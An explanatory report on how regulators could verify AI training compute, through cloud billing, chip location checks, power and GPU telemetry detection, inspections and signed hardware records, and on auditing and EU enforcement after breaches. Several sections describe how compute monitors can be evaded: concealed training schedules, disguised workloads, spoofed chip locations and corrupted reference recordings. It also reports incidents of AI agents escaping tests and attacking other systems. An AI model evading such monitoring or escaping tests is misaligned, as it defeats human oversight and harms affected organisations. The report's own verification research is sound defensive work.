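Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and reports on 90 days of use. Its capacity is 900,000 chip-days. The job logs cover 860,000 and logged idle time covers 25,000, which leaves 15,000 unexplained. That is only 1.7% of capacity, but at 40% utilisation it is enough for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is five times the threshold above which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose, and about a twentieth of the threshold for systemic risk.

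The 1.7% gap may have an innocent cause, such as 167 chips being out of service for the whole period or the entire site losing power for 36 hours. Repair records would support the first explanation, and meter readings would support the second. The regulator therefore needs to know when the missing time occurred and on which chips. It should also set its tolerance in FLOP rather than as a percentage, because a 1.7% gap at a site with 100,000 chips would equal half the threshold for systemic risk.

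Accounts can also balance and still be wrong, because an operator might label a training job as inference or record working chips as idle. A regulator can check the figure for total capacity against sales records and inspections, and the entries for idle time and type of work against power readings and telemetry.

### Cloud providers' records

A cloud provider keeps its own records of a customer's project, and the customer can't edit them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of providers' allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics. The provider would apply the hardware formula to each of a customer's jobs, add up the results for the period and compare the total with the accelerator-hours it had billed.

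Most of these records already exist for billing, but an invoice lists hours rather than operations and doesn't identify the model or its data. No study appears to have measured how often billing records misstate a customer's compute.

Records from one provider also omit whatever the customer rents elsewhere. A customer that rented 2,000 H100s from each of two clouds for 90 days would use about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each. Each total is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but their sum exceeds it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends that providers share information. It also suggests limiting the audits to customers above a set number of GPU-hours in places with a high risk of prohibited use.

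Providers can combine their figures only if they know they are dealing with the same customer. "Know your customer" checks would establish who owns and runs the customer and why it wants the compute. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required American providers to verify their foreign customers. Ansari considers such checks straightforward for a single provider but hard to coordinate across several. He also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data.

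### Where are the chips?

When a company trains in its own data centre, a regulator has no outside provider's records to check the company's report against. The regulator can still compare the chips the company declares with suppliers' sales and with customs data, as Malaysia could do with its planned import disclosures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the facilities for only 15% of the total. None of these records shows how the owner used the chips.

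A chip could help prove its own location. A trusted server would send it a coded challenge, the chip would sign the reply with a secret key, and the server would time the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

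Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that a system for verifying chips' locations would take two to four years to introduce. They also thought it unclear whether current chips protect their keys well enough. Someone who extracted a key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Even with reliable location data, a regulator wouldn't know what the chip was running.

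Undeclared chips are harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

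At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, and 1,000 would take less than ten months. A site too small to recognise from above could therefore train a model that EU law presumes to have systemic risk. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go unrecognised if its owner actively concealed it.

### What can a power meter show?

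Every operation uses energy, so a meter outside the operator's control gives a regulator independent evidence. It is a weak guide to the amount of computation, because the energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the values in the data and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a meter reading could fail to exclude:

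C_hidden ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_declared + ΔE] ÷ r_hidden

C_declared is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each could take. ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy used for anything other than computation, and r_hidden is the least energy an undeclared operation could take. On an Nvidia A100, a declared 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The same energy reading could therefore come from amounts of computation that differ by almost a factor of two.

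Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. With both limits applied, the researchers found that in the worst case a meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because chips run some formats faster than others. It is an upper bound, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity.

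Additional checks, such as re-running the declared work, lowered the bound to 0.059. For the 10,000 H100s in the accounting example, that fraction would equal about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days, nine times the unexplained gap. Power data could expose a large discrepancy at that site, but not one as small as the missing 1.7%.

A meter is more useful for identifying the kind of work the chips are doing. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a facility's meter. Their method detected at least 96% of unconcealed training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using only two readings a second. Each observation lasted five minutes, so a regulator that acted on every alarm could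 expect about three false ones a day.

The most effective attempt at concealment hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, the concealment increased the compute needed for training by 93% to 267%. Other equipment with a similar cycle can set off the alarm, and the method still needs testing at a real data centre. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rates for power-based detection.

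A probe on a single GPU's power cable gives more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings from one H200. The classifier also worked on language models absent from its training data. For one form of disguised training, the detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%, but an extra rule raised it to at least 98%.

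A probe can also check whether the chip is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electrical signature of permitted work on one H200 and used a monitor to flag anything that differed from it. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of test recordings, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If 10,000 GPUs each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day.

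Kimpson used a model with only 168 million parameters, and the result depended on a trustworthy reference recording. When the recording left out a type of permitted work, the monitor usually raised so many alarms that an inspector would notice. But a corrupt recording could make the monitor miss training without showing signs of a fault. An inspector can expose some of these failures by running a known training job and checking that the monitor raises an alarm.

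### Classifying work from telemetry

GPUs have built-in counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine of these signals, read once a second. Across nine GPU models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%.

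When violations are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the classifier's error rate is low. Suppose a cloud provider runs 1,000 jobs and ten are undeclared training. At the measured rates for ordinary work, the classifier would catch all or nearly all of the ten but also flag about 30 legitimate jobs. About three in four flags would be wrong, so a flag would justify requesting job records but wouldn't establish a breach.

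The classifier detects training, but it does not identify the model or its data, or measure the total FLOP. Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with at most eight GPUs, whereas the largest training runs use many thousands.

Most current Nvidia GPUs have these counters, and a cloud provider can use them to monitor a customer who controls only the software on a rented machine. The readings are weaker evidence when the machine's owner is the one being monitored, because the owner could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) notes that current GPUs provide little trusted telemetry and explores measurements of response time and memory behaviour that might work even if the regulator trusts neither the machine nor its operator.

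### Inspections and whistleblowers

An inspector can count the chips on site, as in an export end-use check, and compare their identifiers with sales records. Scher and Thiergart rated such a count as highly feasible within a year. They also proposed tamper-evident seals and cameras to help show that nobody had moved or altered the chips after the visit. No regulator appears to inspect data centres routinely to verify reports of training compute.

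An inspector could check what the chips ran by choosing part of a declared job, repeating it on a computer that both sides trust, and comparing the results. This would test the job log's accuracy directly, but it requires access to the developer's code and enough information to reproduce the work. Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Employees may know about a run that isn't in any of these records. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claim and note that they have strong precedent. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Union's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also include whistleblower protections.

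The absence of a tip is weak evidence that a compute report is complete. No one seems to have measured how often employees would tell a regulator about hidden training. Small sites have few employees, and someone who works on a run may not know whether the company reported it. A tip is most useful if it includes a site, date or project name that the regulator can look for in the records.

### Hardware that signs its own records

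In the most ambitious proposals, the hardware would produce a record that its owner couldn't alter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure "guarantee processor" that would work alongside an AI chip and issue verifiable "receipts" showing what data the chip processed and how. A regulator could check a run's reported compute against the receipts. If every chip at a site had such a processor, missing receipts would also point to unreported work.

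The receipts would also have gaps. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says it is still unclear how to stop additional compute from entering through the inputs. For example, a company could declare a file as ordinary training data when an unreported computation had produced it. The system would not cover chips without the processor.

No current chip can produce records of its use that are reliable enough for a regulator. The H100 has counters for floating-point operations and can prove some facts about its software, but its designers built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, plus four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version that could be added to existing chips in less than two years.

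### How ready are these checks?

Two taxonomies from 2026 compare the methods differently. Ansari reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026 and rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or product exists, even if no regulator uses it. Ansari worked alone, ran no tests and took the more cautious view when sources disagreed.

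Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures from eight proposed agreements by task and ask how small a facility can be before each approach stops working. They don't rate readiness or consider legal and commercial obstacles. Their lower limit of about 10,000 H100s for finding hidden sites is based only on Clymer's analysis.

| Check | Ansari's rating | Main task in Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|
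| Cloud billing records | Currently deployable | Not listed separately |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Monitoring known sites |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Tracking new chips |
| Chip location | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D | Tracking new chips |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI work | Finding hidden sites |
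| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion | Monitoring known sites |
| Site inspection | Currently deployable | Monitoring known sites |
| Whistleblower protections | Not rated | Finding hidden sites |
| Signed hardware records | Requires R&D | Monitoring known sites |

Most of the measured accuracy rates come from work on known hardware. For hidden sites, a regulator has Clymer's small test and estimates of how many chips lack a known owner. A high accuracy rate for a GPU classifier is therefore weak evidence about how many training runs a national reporting system would miss.

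### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

A competitor could use a detailed compute report to learn the release date, size and training efficiency of a company's next model. Cloud records also show which customers are expanding and when. Ansari notes that data protection rules complicate the transfer of such records between the EU and the United States, and that stronger privacy usually means weaker verification.

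Physical measurements can reveal more than the regulator intended, although supporters of telemetry say it doesn't contain model weights, training data or the settings of a training run. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used such measurements to recover neural-network designs and weights, and even users' text. A regulator can reduce this risk by collecting less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector lost little accuracy when they kept only one sample in 256, and a facility meter that takes two readings a second provides far less information about individual calculations.

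Another protection is to analyse the records where they are stored and release only the answer to an agreed question. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a trusted data centre could re-run a declared job and report only whether it matched. The regulator would never receive the code, but the developer would still have to trust the data centre with it. For a company whose code is its main advantage, that may be too much to ask as a routine check.

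The less intrusive methods also require fewer resources. Rahman and Tajdari report that reading the standard counters didn't measurably slow the GPUs, while a more detailed profiling tool added 1,200% to 5,300% to running time. Inspections require trained staff, and a probe on every GPU would require equipment throughout the site and probably continuous supervision.

Many proposals for strong verification are designed to work against a government with the resources to cheat. A national regulator usually deals with companies that can face fines, and it can rely more on invoices and sales records. Ansari argues that hardware controls don't have to be unbreakable, as long as they make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and leave evidence if a state tampers with its chips.

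At the data centre with 15,000 missing chip-days, the regulator could first ask for repair and outage records. If these explained the gap, it wouldn't need to collect any customer's code or data. If they didn't, it could ask for telemetry from the chips and dates concerned, or send an inspector to examine the job logs on site.

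## What happens after a finding of non-compliance?

A discrepancy between two records becomes a finding once an authority or auditor can name the requirement that the project failed to meet. US grant rules set out most of the next steps for publicly funded projects, and the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that could support several of them.

Suppose an authority licenses a company to train one model with up to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and requires it to report all the compute it uses for training. The company reports 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total worked out earlier for 4,096 H100s running for 60 days at 40% utilisation. But the cloud provider's log shows that the company used the same chips for 75 days. At the same utilisation, that comes to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17% over the allowance.

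### How do auditors write a finding?

eCFR's *§ 200.516 Audit findings* defines four main parts of an audit finding on a US federal grant. The criteria are the requirement, such as a term of the award. The condition is what the auditor found, with the supporting facts. The cause is why the condition differs from the criteria, and the effect is the actual or possible consequence.

The auditor must say whether the problem looks isolated or systemic and whether it repeats a finding from the previous audit. The finding includes recommendations, the views of the organisation's officials, and a reference number that later documents must use.

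The invented company broke two requirements, so the auditor would write two findings.

| Part | Finding 1: incomplete report | Finding 2: compute above the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Report all training compute | Use no more than 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Condition | The report covers 60 days; the provider's log shows 75 | About 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation |
| Cause | The reporting script counted only the first training run and missed 15 days of reinforcement learning | Nobody had set the job scheduler to stop at the allowance |
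| Effect | The authority didn't know about the overrun; the true total also exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ | The company has a model that the licence didn't permit |

The auditor would know the condition before the cause. The provider's log shows that the chips were busy, but the company might have spent the 15 days testing the model or training a different one. The company's job records would show what it ran. The auditor should leave the cause blank until seeing them, because a wrong guess would lead the company to fix the wrong thing.

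### Why doesn't the 30% margin cover the gap?

The total from the provider's log is 25% higher than the total the company reported. If the licence used the European Commission's 30% margin for estimates, the company might argue that its report was accurate enough.

That argument fails because the margin exists for quantities that a developer has to estimate, such as utilisation, but the number of days was on record. Both totals use the same chips, peak rate and utilisation, so one is 25% larger than the other whatever the utilisation was. The company left out 61,440 chip-days, a fifth of the time it used. If the authority accepted the argument, a company that trained for 78 days could always report 60.

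Utilisation does matter for the second finding. Over 75 days, the chips would stay within 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP if their average utilisation was below about 34%. The company could therefore admit that its report was incomplete but deny that it had exceeded the allowance. An auditor would ask for the weekly utilisation measurements. If they supported an average of 40%, with a margin of error of 10% on the total compute, the lowest plausible total would be 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second finding would stand.

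The authority also has to grade the findings. Grant auditors distinguish a "significant deficiency" in an organisation's controls from a more serious "material weakness", and they must report questionable costs above $25,000. There appears to be no comparable scale for compute. A sensible scale would be based on whether the error hid a breach of another limit, whether it was deliberate and whether its effects are reversible. By that standard both findings are serious, because compute from the missing days put the project over its licence limit and an EU threshold. Under a licence for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same omission might have been a minor paperwork error.

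### What do the US grant rules require next?

Under 2 CFR 200.511, the funded organisation must write a corrective action plan for every finding. The plan names a person responsible for each correction, describes the action and gives an expected completion date. If the organisation disputes a finding, it must explain its reasons in detail. The organisation must also list earlier findings that remain open, with the year each first arose, and explain why any have recurred.

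These documents go with the audit report to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, a central database that publishes most of them. They are due 30 days after the organisation receives the auditor's report or nine months after the end of the audit period, whichever comes first. The agency that made the grant then has six months after the clearinghouse accepts the report to issue a "management decision". Under section 200.521 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *2 CFR Part 200 Subpart F* (2026), this decision must state whether the agency upholds the finding, why, and what it expects the organisation to do. It should also give a timetable for unfinished corrections and describe any right of appeal. The organisation should start correcting the problem by the time it receives the audit report, without waiting for the decision.

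Those deadlines suit annual accounts better than AI training. If an organisation with a calendar-year audit broke a rule in January 2026, the agency could receive the audit documents as late as the end of September 2027 and issue its decision as late as the end of March 2028. In those 27 months, the invented company could have repeated its 75-day run ten times. A compute licence would need deadlines of days or weeks.

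The test for closing a finding is fairly weak. An organisation that has fully corrected a finding only has to list it and say so. The auditor must report a materially false claim as a new finding, so the main check on whether a correction worked is the next audit. After two years, the organisation may also treat a finding as needing no further action if the agency isn't following it up and never issued a decision. If a compute register used the same rule, a serious overrun could be dropped because the agency didn't have enough staff to pursue it.

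Agencies must encourage cooperation. They can offer "appropriate relief" for past failures when an audit shows they were corrected promptly, but they must make clear that repeated failure will lead to sanctions. This approach would help a compute authority, which relies heavily on companies' own records and wants them to admit mistakes early.

### Tracking the breach to closure

A tracking register is a dated record of each finding and what happens afterwards. An entry can start with an audit or with a company's own report. In Northern Ireland, companies with utility licences must report their own potential compliance problems, and the Utility Regulator's *Licence Compliance Monitoring Framework documents* include standard templates for these reports. The companies also complete an annual statement of compliance. A compute authority could use one template for both company reports and auditors'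 findings, which would make them easier to compare.

The next table shows the invented breach from opening to closure. The named owner, action and completion date come from the US grant rules, but the timetable is only an example.

| Day | Step | Entry in the register | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opening and grading | Company's report and provider's log attached; both findings serious | Open |
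| 1 | Containment | Company stops training, holds back the model and preserves all logs and saved copies | Open, contained |
| 10 | Reply | Company accepts finding 1 but disputes finding 2, claiming 34% utilisation | Finding 2 in dispute |
| 20 | Analysis and decision | Weekly measurements show 40%; job records reveal both causes; authority upholds both findings | Correction due |
| 30 | Corrective action plan | Owner: head of computing. New report by day 35; scheduler limit and monthly invoice check by day 60 | Plan accepted |
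| 35 | First correction | Company files a new total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP | In progress |
| 60 | Evidence | Scheduler stops a test job at a trial limit; invoice check in place | Awaiting test |
| 90 | Decision on the model | After tests, company deletes every version from after the 64th day of training | Awaiting test |
| 150 | Test of effectiveness | Three monthly reports on the company's other projects match the provider's invoices to within 1% | Ready to close |
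| 155 | Closure | Authority records its reasons and the evidence that would make it reopen the case | Closed |

Containment comes before the analysis of cause because the company could otherwise train for another week, or overwrite its logs, while utilisation was still in dispute. There is a gap between day 60 and day 150 because the company has shown by day 60 that it made the changes it promised, but only later reports can show that those changes prevent the same mistake. If the second of those reports had omitted another week of training, the authority would have moved to a penalty or suspended the licence instead of granting more time.

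### What can the European Commission do?

The European Commission normally starts with informal discussions. According to its help page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, technical compliance dialogues are "a first tool of choice" and formal powers are reserved for cases that the dialogues don't resolve. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes those powers as a sequence in which the Commission asks for information, evaluates the model and then requests changes.

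According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, an information request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines for a wrong answer. A company remains responsible for errors even if its lawyers reply on its behalf. The law firm WSGR advises developers to set up accuracy checks before a request arrives. If the invented company sold its model in the EU, the Commission could ask it for invoices and job logs. But Article 91 covers only the model's provider, so the Commission couldn't use it to demand the log directly from the cloud company, whose records exposed the gap.

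If the answers aren't enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. An evaluation would help more with the second finding than with the first, because it could show what the model can do but not how many days the company spent training it.

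The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the measures the Commission can then request. It can ask a company to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which include the duty to keep technical documentation, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The list doesn't include Article 52, which requires companies to notify the Commission of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so for a missing notice the Commission may have to rely on a fine or on its own power to designate the model.

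A company whose model has systemic risk can offer commitments in discussions with the Commission. The Commission can make them binding and end the case, much as it does in competition law, where companies can settle without a formal finding that they broke the rules. A binding commitment could serve as a corrective action plan with legal force. But Article 93 doesn't require such a commitment to specify an owner, a deadline or a test of success, so the Commission would have to write those into its decision.

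The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission can impose it for breaking the Act's rules on these models, supplying incorrect information, ignoring a requested measure or refusing access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum for failures over information and access, but the article sets one limit for all four. The fine applies only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. Failing to notice that a reporting script missed 15 days might well count as negligence, since comparing its output with one invoice would have revealed the error.

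Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose the fine. Each information request or other investigative step restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

Regulation 2026/1755 also covers two steps that the US grant rules handle less well. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only initial evidence of a breach, together with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Such measures would be a legal form of containment, though a 17% overrun alone might not meet the test. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if requested measures prove ineffective, if the company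 breaks its commitments or if the decision rested on misleading information. This makes closure provisional, which is appropriate when the evidence comes largely from the company.

### How has the EU used these powers?

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked leading developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models, and sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

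The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' systems. It sent its first questions in October and more detailed ones on 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A duty to report evidently doesn't guarantee complete reports, even when the incidents are serious and the companies are well known.

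By early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a defence, because some lawyers say that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported. A Commission official replied that it does apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The dispute also matters for compute limits, because a developer that exceeded one during training would say that its model wasn't yet on the market.

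None of these accounts mentions a request for a model's compute figures, and the Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone under these powers. Staffing may limit how many cases it can pursue. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

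### Correction before punishment in the United States

The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, H.R. 9183, would put a corrective step for data centres' environmental reports into law. It would cover AI data centres above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Fifty megawatts is enough for about 40,000 H100s at the 1.25 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier. Operators would report their energy and water use, pollution and electronic waste to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, but wouldn't have to report FLOP.

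If an operator broke the reporting rules, the agency would first have to seek corrective action. It could impose a penalty only if no report arrived within six months of the due date. The amount would depend on the size of the operator's facilities and the length of the delay. The Senate's companion bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, has the same sequence.

The sequence suits an operator that forgot a deadline, but the penalty clause mentions only missing reports. An operator that filed on time but left out a fifth of its electricity use would face a request for correction and, on the bill's wording, no penalty under that clause. A law on compute reports that copied this clause would let the invented company escape a fine but penalise an honest company that filed seven months late.

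In export control, the process can start with a company's voluntary disclosure, which the Bureau of Industry and Security advises for violations of its older chip control. A data centre that discovers it has rented too much capacity to a restricted customer can cut off access the same day, but it can't recover any model the customer has already trained and copied elsewhere.

### Which breaches can't be undone?

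The hypothetical company could correct its report in an afternoon. It could also file a late notice with the European Commission, but the Commission would still have lost preparation time. The company cannot recover a log it never kept, although the cloud provider's records might replace part of it. Correcting the records would not fix the overrun, because the extra training has already changed the model.

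Deletion would come closest to restoring compliance with the licence. Developers save copies of a model during training, so the company would only have to delete the versions made after it exceeded its allowance. The invented project passed its allowance early on the 65th day, so a copy from the end of the 64th would comply. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, going back to that copy would waste about $2.7 million of computing, compared with $18 million for deleting everything.

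Nobody can be sure that a company has deleted every copy of a model. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inspector can watch the company erase the copies it has declared but can't prove that no others exist. The company may also have used the model's outputs to train another one. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request a recall but doesn't mention deletion, and a recall has little effect if other people have already downloaded the weights.

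The authority could also let the company keep the model but restrict its use, for instance to internal research or to a service where the company can monitor customers and cut them off. This preserves whatever is useful about the model and works reasonably well while the weights stay in one place. But someone has to check the restriction for as long as the model exists, so the condition on the model could stay on the register indefinitely, even after the authority closes the finding about the scheduler.

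The authority could also evaluate the model after the overrun and base its decision on the results. Evaluators could compare the copy from day 64 with the final version to see what the unlicensed training had added. The authority would learn much more about the danger from this comparison than from the size of the overrun. However, the tests might miss a harmful capability, and the company could have been using the model internally in the meantime. If a good result let the company keep everything it had gained, other developers would also learn that they could exceed their allowance and ask for approval later.

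These options work best in sequence. The authority should have the model tested before anyone deletes it, because deletion destroys the evidence. It should then require the company to return to the last compliant copy, unless there is a strong public reason to keep the later one. If the tests show the compliant copy is also dangerous, the authority should restrict it too. A company that reported its own mistake could get a smaller fine, but it shouldn't be allowed to keep the unlicensed version in return.

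If the cloud provider had sent the kind of automatic warning that Egan and Heim propose, set at 90% of the allowance, the company and the authority would have received it on the 58th day of training. They would have had six days to stop the run or agree on a new limit before the run exceeded the allowance.

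## How well have reporting and corrective-action systems worked in other fields?

No authority appears to have tracked a breach of a compute limit from discovery to closure, so evidence on whether the process works has to come from other fields. Only about a third of Europe's data centres filed in the first round of a new energy-reporting scheme. In American nuclear power, banking and federal grants, companies and officials have recorded serious problems that went uncorrected for months or years.

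Most of the evidence on corrective action comes from inquiries into single failures, which show how a system broke down but not how often it works.

### Do firms file their reports?

The EU's energy-reporting scheme is the closest comparison because it covers some of the buildings that a compute register would. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy use, water use and other indicators to a European database every year. At the 1.25 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 500 kilowatts is enough for about 400 H100s.

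In the first round, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres (35%) reported, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). The share was 73% in Germany, 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden, and six countries supplied no usable figures. The true response rate is uncertain because no country could say how many data centres it had. The assessment relied largely on a voluntary online directory, which may miss some sites and include others too small to be required to report. A compute authority would also struggle to determine its response rate unless it had a list of everyone required to file.

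Many of the reports were also wrong. The consultants judged about 77% of the reporting centres reliable, so only about 27% of the estimated total had filed a plausible report. Some centres' figures implied that they had run at full load for more than the 8,760 hours in a year. Others reported that their computers used more energy than the whole building, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. An online form could reject such entries immediately. A compute form could similarly reject a chip-hour total larger than the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period, but it would accept a plausible false entry, such as 60 days of training when the true figure was 75.

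Some operators didn't have the information. More than half of the reporting centres were colocation sites, which rent out space, power and cooling to customers who own the servers. The customers often control the data about those servers, and confidentiality clauses can prevent the operator from sharing it. An authority that wanted FLOP figures from such a site would have to require the customer to report them.

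Missing figures can matter more than the number of incomplete reports suggests. In the Netherlands, 27% of reporting facilities hadn't given their total and computing energy use, but those facilities had 48% of the reported floor space (Uptime Institute, 2025). The European Commission's database may also have captured only about a quarter of data centres' electricity use in 2024. Dnews' *Η Κομισιόν κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers*, relaying a Politico story, gives 20.7 terawatt-hours for 2025 based on the Commission's incomplete data, 26% more than in 2024, which implies about 16 terawatt-hours for 2024. The Commission estimated actual consumption that year at about 68 terawatt-hours, according to iEnergeia's *Η Ευρωπαϊκή Επιτροπή ενισχύει την ενεργειακή απόδοση και τη βιωσιμότητα των κέντρων*, although that figure could include centres below the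 reporting threshold.

Since October 2021, Australian banks, insurers, lenders and other licensed financial firms have had to tell the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) about significant breaches of their duties, normally within 30 days of learning of them. In the first nine months, 6% of licensees lodged a report. The share rose to 9% in the year to June 2023 and 10% in the year to June 2024, according to ASIC's *Insights from the reportable situations regime* (2024).

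ASIC doesn't appear to have published a later share. The dashboard that replaced its annual reports in October 2025 gives only industry-wide data, according to Mondaq's *ASIC launches the reportable situations data dashboard*. Later counts would also be hard to compare with earlier ones, because ASIC now exempts more breaches that firms fix quickly. Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC issues additional targeted relief under the reportable situations regime* (2025) says firms now have 60 days instead of 30 to correct a breach and qualify for the exemption.

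Among financial services licensees, 81% of those with revenue of at least A$1 billion lodged a breach report, compared with 10% of those below A$50 million. These figures are not compliance rates, since a firm with no significant breach has nothing to lodge. Large firms also have more customers and more chances to break a rule, which explains some of the difference. The difference is still suspicious, and ASIC believes that small firms also under-report (Dew 2024, *Small AFSLs on the rise but breach reporting low*).

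A compute authority could reduce this ambiguity by requiring a return even when there is nothing to declare, as the 2024 US draft rule would have done for a limited period. A false return would then be a breach in itself. The authority would still need another way to find undeclared breaches. In Australia, firms said they had learned of the breach through complaints in 28% of the reports that involved customers' financial losses. But a company that trains a model for longer than allowed may have no customer who would notice.

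### Can outsiders check the reports?

Publishing reports would let journalists, researchers and competitors look for gaps, but a 2024 EU law forbids the Commission and national governments to release energy figures for individual data centres. Reporters for Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) asked authorities in all 27 member states for the data. Many refused because they considered it confidential, and others because they didn't have it, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*. Of 186 large Dutch data centres, only 44 had public electricity figures.

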